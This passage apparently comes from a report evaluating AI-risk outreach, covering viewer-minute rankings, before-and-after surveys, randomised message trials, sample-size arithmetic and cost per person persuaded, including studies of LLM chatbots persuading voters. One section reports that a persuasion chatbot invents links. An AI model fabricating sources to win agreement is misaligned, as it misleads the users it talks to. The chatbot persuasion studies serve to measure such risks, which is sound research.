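The bottom row is the most credible, but it still contains a tenfold disagreement that no data can settle. Trazzi defended his weight with evidence that 88% of his viewers were over 25 and more than half lived in rich countries. Abramovitch thought that clips from other people's podcasts conveyed a message poorly. Trazzi first gave his clips a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it after another commenter objected and he noticed that Cognitive Revolution had only 0.5.

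The assumption that people watch 33% of a video is also too high in some cases and too low in others. Viewers watched about 12% of Trazzi's most popular podcasts, compared with about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos. If 12% is typical of podcasts, the estimate for any podcast that didn't supply its own records is nearly three times too high. Miles's corrected watch time, however, implies that his viewers saw nearly half of each video. For the two long videos from 80,000 Hours, the figures were 29% and 35%, close to the assumed 33%.

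Sometimes the costs and views are for different work. The entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast paired a budget of 500,000 dollars with 17 million views, but those views covered the institute's whole channel, and about 12 million were for three films on killer drones and nuclear war. Trazzi counted roughly a million for the podcast itself. Using his count would lower the podcast from 35 views per dollar to 2, and from fourth place to ninth. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used views for the whole channel and said the estimate had a wide margin of error.

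Subjective weights can reverse a ranking. Before weighting, Trazzi's TikTok account, at 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, beats Miles's original 31.6 by five to one. With Abramovitch's weights, Miles wins by 379 to 16. If a rater instead accepts Trazzi's weight for his own account and gives Miles's audience a weight of 4, as Abramovitch did for Rational Animations, Trazzi leads again, by 160 to 126. Abramovitch gave Miles a higher weight after asking roughly 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Miles first. This is decent evidence that he reached people who go to such gatherings, but it doesn't show that his average viewer is worth three times as much as someone else's.

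Alignment can change a score even more, because it can make the score negative. A donor who shares ControlAI's fear that everyday complaints about AI will distract from extinction risk might give a video on job losses zero or less, while one who agrees with the Seismic Foundation might give it close to 1. Abramovitch expected such differences and invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

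### Whether minutes are the right thing to buy

People can watch a video without believing it. One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a malaria charity hands out instead of the cases it prevents. Abramovitch accepted that viewing time was an imperfect proxy for engagement, and said he ultimately wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments. The fidelity weight is supposed to reflect how well the audience takes in the message, but it uses no answers from viewers. Abramovitch set it after watching the videos himself and talking to Chen and others.

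Several critics thought that counting minutes favours long videos too much, even as a measure of attention. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, though the longer video produces more viewer-minutes. Dickens argued that the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. Abramovitch asked when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. He wasn't sure about Kaufman's choice, but would take 5 or 6 million viewers of the hour-long video over 100 million of the two-minute one. That preference makes an hour worth at least 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, compared with 30 times in the formula, which implies a mild discount for length.

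Advertising prices provide some outside evidence. Spartz earned about 7 dollars per thousand views on a 40-minute video and 4 dollars on a 10-minute one, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. He also said that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video, and that creators who make only short clips have little influence over their audiences. Advertising prices are only a rough guide, because advertisers care about purchases rather than beliefs, but they suggest that Kaufman and Dickens are right about long videos and Abramovitch is right about very short ones.

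80,000 Hours has struggled with a similar conversion. It guesses that an hour of watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour of reading its website, because viewers are less selected and more passive than readers. Its first long video cost 11 cents per hour watched, or between 33 cents and 33 dollars per equivalent hour of reading. 80,000 Hours considers even 33 dollars competitive with its other programmes, but says it lacks good data on who is watching and whether they change their behaviour.

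In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed dropping minutes altogether and multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. His main example was a video by the channel Siliconversations, devoted almost entirely to getting viewers to email their representatives through a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or about 2.5 per hundred views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi had heard from both groups, produced far fewer emails. Counting emails gets closer to what funders want, but it favors whatever is easiest to ask for. Trazzi conceded that it could miss a video that starts someone on a career change years later.

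### Paid views and the next dollar

Trazzi also complained that some podcasts in the ranking had bought many of their views. He pointed to the ratio of likes to views, saying that 50 likes on 20,000 views would be 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people had found themselves. Abramovitch replied that this was not a problem because the costs include the advertising, and that paying to distribute a video can be as sensible as paying to make it.

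His reply holds only if the watch time is real. If the host of a 90-minute podcast buys views at 3 cents each and those viewers leave after 15 seconds, each dollar buys 33 views and about 8 viewer-minutes. An evaluator who assumes that everyone watches a third of the episode would credit each view with 30 minutes and calculate about 1,000 viewer-minutes per dollar. Watch-time records remove this error, but they don't show whether a person who was shown an advertisement is as receptive as one who chose the video. Chen agreed with a critic that by default the first person probably isn't.

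The larger limitation for funders is that the ranking gives average costs for channels that already exist. AI in Context's second long video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, has since provided a rough test of what additional spending buys. It took a similar amount of work to the first and cost about 174,000 dollars, but had under a third of the first one's watch time by December 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the cost at 39 cents per hour, against 11 cents for the first. The first had been out for three months longer, though views of both had tailed off by then. A donor relying on the first video's average would have expected more than three times the watch time that the second delivered.

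Even 39 cents is better than 80,000 Hours had expected, since it had predicted 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video, which reached 8.9 million. When results vary this much, a few hits determine the average, and a ranking of channels people have heard of leaves out those that failed unnoticed. The host of Doom Debates made the opposite complaint, that judging a young show by its first year ignores its chance of growing. Abramovitch declined to count future growth because every creator would claim it. As a compromise, Dickens suggested using a channel's record to estimate how its next video will do, and trusting the records of channels with many videos more than those of channels with one or two.

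### Buying someone else's audience

A campaign can pay for a place on an established channel instead of building its own. ControlAI paid for the SciShow episode, which had 1.8 million views, and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, for a 2025 collaboration that had 1.6 million. Each video drew roughly 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined, which had about 8,000.

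The newspaper gives no prices for the sponsored videos or for running ControlAI's channel, so we can't tell whether sponsorship is the better buy. Spartz estimates that a sponsor might pay 30,000 to 70,000 dollars for a video with a million views. If ControlAI paid at that rate, the SciShow episode cost between 54,000 and 126,000 dollars, or 3 to 7 cents per view. If ControlAI's own videos were short clips that took staff a few hours and cost 400 dollars altogether, they cost 5 cents per view. ControlAI may have paid much more or much less in either case.

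Besides the price, an evaluator would need to know how much of each video dealt with extinction, how long people watched that part, and whether the creator would have covered the subject anyway. SciShow's star, Hank Green, had already published unsponsored interviews about AI on his personal channel. He also told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill everyone, so a sponsor can't assume that the rest of a creator's output will support its message. On the other hand, SciShow's viewers hadn't gone looking for a campaign about AI, whereas people who find ControlAI's channel may well be convinced already.

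### Attempts to improve the measure

Abramovitch planned to extend the ranking to podcasts, books, articles and open letters, but no revised edition seems to have appeared by October 2026. Others have used the same unit for different kinds of outreach. Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory calculated 254 minutes per dollar for newspaper and magazine articles, though he based most of his readership estimate on circulation and thought it might be too high. A commenter estimated 228 viewer-minutes per dollar for the short film *Writing Doom*, using a 20,000-dollar prize in place of the film's unknown cost.

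Funders and organisers started using the unit before anyone had tested it. Mox, a San Francisco meeting space, advertised a three-month fellowship for twenty new creators on the grounds that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 viewer-minutes. That average comes from established channels, and there is little reason to expect beginners to match it.

A student at Berkeley posted a proposal on Manifund to test QAVM for $14,800. About 80 people would attend eight watch parties, where researchers would record how well attendees understood the videos and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score comments and transcripts from about 50 videos, using criteria reviewed by four experts. The results would show whether YouTube's figures predict understanding and whether raters give the same video similar scores. But people who sign up for a watch party in Berkeley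 are unlikely to resemble SciShow's audience. The study also couldn't show whether the videos had changed anyone's mind, because it would have no comparison group.

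## Testing whether a message changes minds

Tests of messages about AI risk range from asking viewers whether they changed their minds to randomly assigning thousands of people to different messages. The quicker methods have tended to produce larger estimates of the effect. Some of that difference probably comes from the methods, so an evaluator needs to know how each one can bias the results.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

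The simplest method is to show people a message and then ask how much it changed their views. The forum post *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* introduces a chatbot that argues that AI poses an existential risk. The chatbot's makers collect such ratings from its users. Noah Wilson's pilot study, in *Effective AI Outreach*, also relied on participants' own reports of change.

To answer accurately, a user has to remember what she thought before the conversation, compare it with what she thinks now, and ignore anything else that influenced her. A user who put the chance of extinction at 20% both before and after may still report a large change because she now has better reasons for that estimate. A user who already agreed with the chatbot may rate it highly to show approval. Users who find the chatbot irritating may close the window without rating it.

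In the discussion of the chatbot, one reader asked whether the same technique could persuade people of false beliefs. Another commenter defended the chatbot's arguments as valid and rigorous, but conceded that it invents links. High user ratings don't show that the chatbot is accurate, because people can be pleased with a conversation that misinformed them. An evaluator could ask users factual questions afterwards and publish the error rate alongside the number persuaded.

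### Asking before and after

If researchers ask the same question before and after a message, they don't have to rely on participants' memories. Alexia Georgiadis did this for the Existential Risk Observatory with 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would. They then read an article or watched a video about AI risk and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of each group named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, with a range of 26% to 64% across groups.

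The second measure counts people who rank AI higher after the message but ignores those who rank it lower. Suppose 50 people rank threats to humanity twice, with no message in between. Their answers will vary a little, and perhaps ten will rank AI higher the second time, ten lower and thirty the same. Nothing has changed overall, but on this measure awareness has risen in 20% of the group. As a commenter on the study suggested, the average probability is a better guide because falls in some people's estimates cancel out rises in others'.

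Even the average includes demand effects. Each participant answered a question about AI and extinction, saw a journalist or scientist warn about it, and then answered the question again, so it was easy to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Some people will raise their number to be helpful, and others because repeating their first answer might suggest they hadn't paid attention. The open-ended question is also weak because AI is still fresh in people's minds, as asteroids would be after a film about asteroids.

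The short gap between the two answers has an advantage, because news is unlikely to change people's minds in the few minutes it takes to read an article. Over a few months, news matters a great deal. When the Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round in April 2023, 12.3% of participants named AI before seeing any material, up from 6.9% in December 2022, although the second round included only Americans.

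The second round tested seven more articles and videos, again with 50 people for each. Its organisers concluded that trusted outlets are more effective, because 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist named AI for the first time or ranked it higher, compared with about 30% for Fox News. But the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 19 points, and comparing the best of seven results with the worst exaggerates the contrast. The items also differed in content, length and speaker. Of the two articles in Time, the one by Yudkowsky raised the average probability by 11 points and the one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4, so trust in the outlet can't explain all the differences. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names.

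Participants in both rounds came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. One commenter warned that its users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Researchers would therefore at least have to reweight the averages before applying them to a whole country.

### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same design with a live audience. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. In anonymous surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming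 that companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

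The median rose by 20 points, but the mean rose by only about 6, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are sorted from lowest to highest. A few people choosing a higher range were enough to move the median to the midpoint of the next range.

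Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if rises and falls were equally likely, so chance is a poor explanation. Demand effects are a better one, because the audience had just spent an hour listening to the speaker argue that AI is likely to kill everyone, and he was still in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it. They were also the moderator and the speaker, so an independent evaluator would have been preferable.

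Self-selection is easier to see here than in most studies. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the talk could convert very few of them on that question. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Attendees also chose whether to answer the surveys. Forty completed only the first, and if some of them left early because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate its effect.

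Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to move newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The pattern is plausible, but the groups are small, and attendees reported their prior knowledge only after the talk, which may have affected their answers. A newcomer who spends an evening hearing about extinction is probably more open to persuasion than one who comes across an advertisement, so even if the result is accurate for attendees, it may be a poor guide to how 200,000 strangers would respond.

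Before-and-after surveys can also mislead through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a campaign recruits only sceptics, people who put the chance of extinction below 5%. Some of them would usually say 10% but answered in a hurry or in a good mood. When the campaign asks again a week later, many of these people will return to their usual answer, and the average will rise even if its video had no effect. Reports of success with sceptics therefore deserve more suspicion. Neither the Observatory nor the Harvard study selected people by their first answer, so regression to the mean doesn't explain their overall results. Kestin and Soares also found that people's starting estimates didn't significantly predict whether they would change.

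### Randomised experiments

Random assignment corrects for several of these problems. People in the comparison group also answer inconsistently and drift back from extreme answers, so subtracting their result removes these changes from the estimate.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the largest experiments on existential-risk messages. They tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. According to the abstract, the catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people much more throughout. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording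 their plans before they collected the data.

This is good evidence that extinction messages work on at least one outcome, and that they do so without reducing people's other concerns about AI. It is weaker evidence about effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that talk of extinction might still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention even if individuals remain as worried as before about present harms. A headline is also a very small amount of outreach. It is cheap, and quick to read, but the concern it produces may fade quickly, so a cost estimate would need both the size of the increase and a later measurement.

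AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared individual arguments for AI risk by surveying Americans. Nathan Young and a colleague had collected the arguments and wondered whether the ones they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. The colleague called it "a casual little survey." It had about 570 participants, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When participants saw counterarguments alongside the arguments, they lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

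That is about a fifth of the rise in the Observatory's first study. Part of the gap may reflect the difference between a written argument and a news video, so demand effects may not explain all of it. The survey also included a control argument to show how much people's answers move when they read something that isn't expected to persuade them. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the control was among the items that raised estimates least, as expected, but the argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did even worse. The most effective arguments concerned ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for instance because change comes too fast. With so many arguments and so few people, the exact order could easily change if someone repeated the survey.

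The reversal caused by counterarguments is harder to dismiss as noise. It matters for campaigns because people who see a video at home may also see someone rebut it. A reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. If the reply reversed the result again, participants would seem to be agreeing with whichever argument they saw last, and neither result would be strong evidence of what they believe the next day. People's answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button. Researchers should therefore use the same format for everyone and be careful when comparing studies that used different formats.

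In a preregistered trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index of mobilisation, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigns to focus on more immediate harms, describes the trial.

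If the essay's account is right, this is the strongest evidence so far that extinction is a poor theme for getting people to act. A randomised comparison of themes is much better evidence than a poll about which themes people like, and signing a petition takes more commitment than answering a poll. But the index doesn't show how many people each theme would move. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the results relative to the best theme. If so, a score of 14 could reflect a large disadvantage or a small one. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it includes people who would have signed anyway. Because the trial measured mobilisation, it could also miss a message that made people believe in extinction risk without making them more willing to sign.

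The essay reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The evidence for this is weaker than for the ranking of themes, because the lab randomised what participants read but not how angry they were. People who were already inclined to sign petitions about AI may also have been angrier about it. Anger about child safety rose in participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok was getting the most attention. Everyone in the trial could have seen that news, so it didn't favour one group, but it may have made some themes more effective than they would be in a quieter month.

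### Why a compelling message may not persuade

The Seismic Foundation's message test also put extinction last, but it ranked reactions to messages and didn't measure changes in view. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and each respondent answered 15 questions, comparing four messages in each. The test didn't record respondents' views before and after they read the messages, and it had no control group that saw no messages. The results therefore don't include an estimate of a treatment effect, though Trippenbach and colleagues present them as experimental validation.

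The ranking of themes also depends heavily on how well the authors wrote each message. One message about mental health, in which a user says that an AI therapist made him doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the score of its theme. Respondents picked the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of three extinction messages might have scored higher too. The abstract says that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the detailed results.

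Such ratings are probably poor predictors of persuasion. Suppose that 100 people see two messages. The first says that AI companies must protect children. Ninety people already think so and call the message compelling, and nobody changes their mind. The second says that AI could cause human extinction. Eighty people find it far-fetched, ten already believe it, and ten come to believe it. The first message gets the higher rating, but only the second changes anyone's mind. Ratings reflect whether people agree with a message, like it, find it well written and consider its subject important, while persuasion depends on the minority of people who can still change their minds.

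AI Impacts provides a small test of whether people's ratings of an argument reflect how much it changes their minds. Participants rated how compelling they found each argument. The average rating for every argument, including the control, fell between 2 and 3, but the arguments differed in how much they changed people's estimates of the risk. A campaign that relied on the ratings would have had little reason to choose a real argument over the control.

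Focus groups can also mislead, because participants hear one another's answers and one confident person can sway the room. Participants spend much longer discussing an advertisement than anyone would at home, and they may start predicting what other people would find convincing. Focus groups are still useful for finding out what people mean. Those run for Seismic showed that people care deeply about their jobs but rarely see AI's effect on them as a political matter, because they think retraining is their own responsibility. Even so, jobs came first in Seismic's message test. In Social Change Lab's trial, jobs scored well below environmental damage, which Seismic hadn't included. Worry about their jobs may lead people to call a message compelling without giving them much reason to write to a legislator.

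### How to run a test

Suppose the nonprofit with the $10,000 video wants a proper estimate of the video's effect. Its published plan already specifies the outcome and the three-month follow-up. The nonprofit should now add the sample size, the placebo and the method of analysis to the plan.

The sample should resemble the people the campaign hopes to reach. For a national campaign, researchers should set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education, region and past vote, then weight the results to correct any remaining imbalances. The invitation should describe a survey about online videos without mentioning AI, or it will attract people who are already interested in AI. If participants don't learn the full purpose in advance, the researchers should explain it at the end.

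A computer then assigns each person to the nonprofit's video or to a placebo, a message of the same length and format that shouldn't affect the outcome. Both groups watch a video and answer questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the content. The choice of placebo depends on the question. Comparison with a gardening video measures the effect of the whole message, including the reminder that AI exists. Comparison with a video about some ordinary use of AI measures what the argument about extinction adds to that reminder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) took the second approach. The study randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. The baseline passage was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's).

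The researchers must count everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, including those who stopped watching. People who closed the extinction video after thirty seconds are probably those it annoyed or bored, and the gardening video will have lost a different sort of person. Dropping both sets of quitters because they hardly saw the videos would leave the two groups no longer comparable.

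Participants should answer once straight after the video and again some weeks later, to show whether the message changes minds at all and whether the change lasts. The Observatory reports in its summary that about half of such effects tend to persist, but it cites earlier research for this and didn't follow up participants in its own studies. The second survey also helps with demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Random assignment doesn't remove these effects, because only the group that watched a video about extinction can guess what that answer is. If researchers repeat the question weeks later among others about schools and prices, fewer people will connect it with the video. Measuring a real action, such as signing a petition, also helps, because people are less likely to give their name and email address just to please a researcher.

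Asking the question before the video as well as after it makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can account for each person's initial answer. But it also reveals to participants what the study is about. Researchers can avoid this by first asking the question a week or two before the video, in a survey that covers several other subjects.

### How many people to ask

The most common flaw in these studies is that they are too small for the effects they look for. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

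n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the share of people who would hold the view without the message and d is the treatment effect, both written as decimals, so that five points is 0.05.

The formula comes from comparing the effect with chance variation. If two groups of n people see equally ineffective messages, the gap between them will still vary from one trial to the next, with a standard error (the typical size of this variation) of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A gap larger than 1.96 standard errors arises by chance only 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat it as statistically significant. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall below this threshold half the time, and the effect would go undetected. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n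 gives the formula.

These calculations use p = 0.5, which requires the largest groups. For a five-point effect, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people in each group. Halving the effect always quadruples the required sample. For a one-point effect, the divisor is 0.0001 and n is about 39,200.

In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted 13,175 dollars to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments in Britain and the United States. That is about 8 dollars each if the figure covers both countries together. The table applies this price to a test with one message and one placebo, and leaves out salaries and follow-up surveys.

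| Effect to detect | People per group | Total | Recruitment at 8 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 784 | 6,000 dollars |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,136 | 25,000 dollars |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 157,000 dollars |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 | 627,000 dollars |

A nonprofit can't sensibly spend $157,000 testing a $10,000 video. The test makes more sense for a multimillion-dollar campaign, or for a group of nonprofits that all want to know whether a certain kind of message works. Measuring each person's view before they see the message reduces the cost. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by about half, and detecting a five-point effect takes around 800 people per group.

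Following people for three months raises the cost again. If a third of participants don't return, the nonprofit has to recruit about 2,350 people per group to keep 1,568. If the effect has also shrunk from 5 points to 2.5, the nonprofit needs 6,272 people per group to return, so it must recruit over 9,400 per group. Dropout is more serious if the two groups lose different kinds of people, so the researchers should compare the people who left each group.

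Testing more messages also requires more participants. A randomised test of Seismic's 18 messages against a placebo would need nearly 30,000 people to reliably detect five-point effects. The foundation got its ranking from 1,063 people, which explains why campaigns like rating exercises. But if ratings predict persuasion badly, using them to choose finalists may eliminate the best message. It is probably better to test two or three quite different messages in a randomised trial. Even then, the winner's measured effect will tend to be too high, because luck usually contributes to the top result. A second test with new participants gives a fairer estimate.

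Differences in a message's effect between groups are even harder to detect. A campaign might want to know whether its video persuades liberals five points more than conservatives. If the audience is half liberal and half conservative, detecting that difference takes about 12,500 people, four times as many as detecting a five-point effect on the whole audience.

The formula also applies to existing studies. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in each country and 1,600 people in total, or about 100 per group, which would have been enough to detect only differences of at least about 20 points. The British trial was much larger. If it kept the eight groups, each had about 430 people, and it could reliably detect differences of at least about eight points in the share who signed the petition. The Harvard study could also have randomly assigned half of the attendees to answer only before the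 talk and half only after it, so that nobody felt pressure to appear to have changed their mind. With 90 people in each half, however, it could have reliably detected only differences of at least about 21 points.

When small studies find an effect, they tend to overstate it. With 200 people per group, a difference has to reach about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is two points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least five times too large, and these are the results campaigns are most likely to publish.

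A message may have worked even if its measured effect is not statistically significant. Suppose the nonprofit tests its video on 1,568 people per group and measures an effect of one percentage point. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 4.5. If even a one-point gain held among 200,000 different viewers, the video would persuade 2,000 more people. The nonprofit should publish the whole range instead of announcing that the video didn't work.

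## Calculating dollars per additional person persuaded

An estimate of the cost per additional person persuaded combines the price of showing someone a message with how often the message changes a mind. Because a survey experiment is likely to overstate what the message does in ordinary life, and because the effect fades, the formula includes a correction for each:

cost per additional person persuaded = cost per exposure ÷ (survey effect × real-world discount × share lasting)

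| Term | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per exposure | The price of one person seeing the message once (for an advertisement, the CPM divided by 1,000) | The campaign's invoices or, before it starts, the platform's price estimates |
| Survey effect | The treatment effect straight after the message, as a decimal | A randomised experiment |
| Real-world discount | The fraction of the survey effect that remains when people meet the message in ordinary life | A field experiment or, more often, expert judgement |
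| Share lasting | The effect on the date that matters, divided by the immediate effect | A second survey of the same people |

The word "discount" can mislead, because a discount of 1% here keeps only 1% of the effect. If the survey effect was measured at a follow-up weeks later, the evaluator should leave out the last term to avoid counting the fading twice.

### A hundred dollars per voter

The fullest worked example is about elections. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked whether a chatbot could persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary campaign advertising. They ran two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people. In one, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.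 Others chatted with an AI model that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 points immediately afterwards, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later.

The other experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. They raised agreement by 10 to 19 points, and the chatbot did no better overall. Chen and colleagues didn't follow up these participants, so their calculation for video uses the five-week result from the first experiment:

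1. Political practitioners told them that advertising in the 2024 election had cost about 50 dollars per thousand impressions, or 5 cents each.
2. The effect after five weeks was 5 points, or 0.05.
3. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement that they couldn't skip. The lowest answer was 1%, the median 14% and the highest 60%. Chen and colleagues used the 1%.
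4. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.01 gives 0.0005, or one additional person for every 2,000 impressions. At 5 cents each, 2,000 impressions cost 100 dollars.

A version of the study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. It gives the same figure of 100 dollars for traditional methods, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

The estimate is useful because readers can check every step, but some of the steps are weak. Chen and colleagues sometimes call the result a cost per vote, but they measured agreement with a policy and didn't check how anyone voted. They also attribute the 5 points to the tuition question, but their appendix gives 7.0 points for that question after five weeks (and 15.7 immediately). Five is closer to the average for the three immigration questions they asked. Using 7.0 points lowers the cost to 71 dollars, while the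 other two questions, at 4.3 and 3.4 points, give 116 and 147 dollars. The cost per person for the same video, at the same price and discount, can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on which question the evaluator picks.

The price and the effect don't quite match either, because the effect comes from a three-minute video and campaigns usually buy much shorter slots. The difference in length may matter less than it seems, since a 43-second immigration advertisement in the second experiment raised support for the tuition policy by 19 points, but nobody knows how much of that increase lasted. The experts predicted the effect one day after viewing, so their answers already include a day of fading.

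### How much the discount matters

The table repeats the calculation for the same 5-point effect, with the experts' other answers and with Google's price range for unskippable YouTube ads. Chen and colleagues report that range as $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand impressions.

| Price per thousand impressions | 1% discount | 14% discount | 60% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 100 dollars | 7.14 dollars | 1.67 dollars |
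| 8.10 dollars | 16.20 dollars | 1.16 dollars | 0.27 dollars |
| 2.70 dollars | 5.40 dollars | 0.39 dollars | 0.09 dollars |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, even though the video and its viewers are the same. Chen and colleagues say they chose 1% because field experiments often find that campaigns persuade hardly anyone, and because experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasion. These are good reasons to suspect that 14% is too high, but they don't justify 1% in particular, which may be one person's guess.

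The 50-dollar price is also specific to its setting, because rival campaigns bid up advertising before an election. A nonprofit advertising about AI when no election is near might pay closer to Google's range. It can learn its actual price from its invoices, but it can't use them to estimate the discount.

### Chatbots with and without a discount

Chen and colleagues spent about 200 dollars on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. They then offered one dollar for taking part, and finally calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. Running the AI model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the expense was in recruiting people.

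| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Per person persuaded, no discount | Per person persuaded, 14% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | 3.68 dollars | 74 dollars | 526 dollars |
| Meta advertisement with one-dollar payment | 2.64 dollars | 53 dollars | 377 dollars |
| Prolific | 2.39 dollars | 48 dollars | 341 dollars |

The published range of 48 to 74 dollars comes from the undiscounted column, so comparing it with 100 dollars for video assumes that a chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in ordinary life while a video keeps a hundredth. That assumption is cautious in a paper about the dangers of chatbots, because it makes them look as threatening as possible, but it heavily favors the chatbot when a donor is choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement.

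It is reasonable to discount chatbots less than videos, because a person who types replies is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an impression, so it has to keep 48 to 74 times as much of its effect to be equally good value. If videos keep 1% of their effect, chatbots would have to keep 48% to 74%, which is just possible. If videos keep 14%, chatbots can't match their value even with no discount. The Meta conversations also suggest that chatbots need some discount. When Chen and colleagues offered users a dollar, 59% of those who opened a conversation typed nothing, and Meta's users were less willing to engage than Prolific's.

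These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the tuition test with four models available in August 2025. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, against 13.5 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, against about 6 for an advertisement from the earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the samples. If the gain on tuition lasted as well as the older chatbots' effect, the undiscounted cost per person would fall by about a third, to between 32 and 49 dollars. This is a guess, because Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinion only straight after the conversation.

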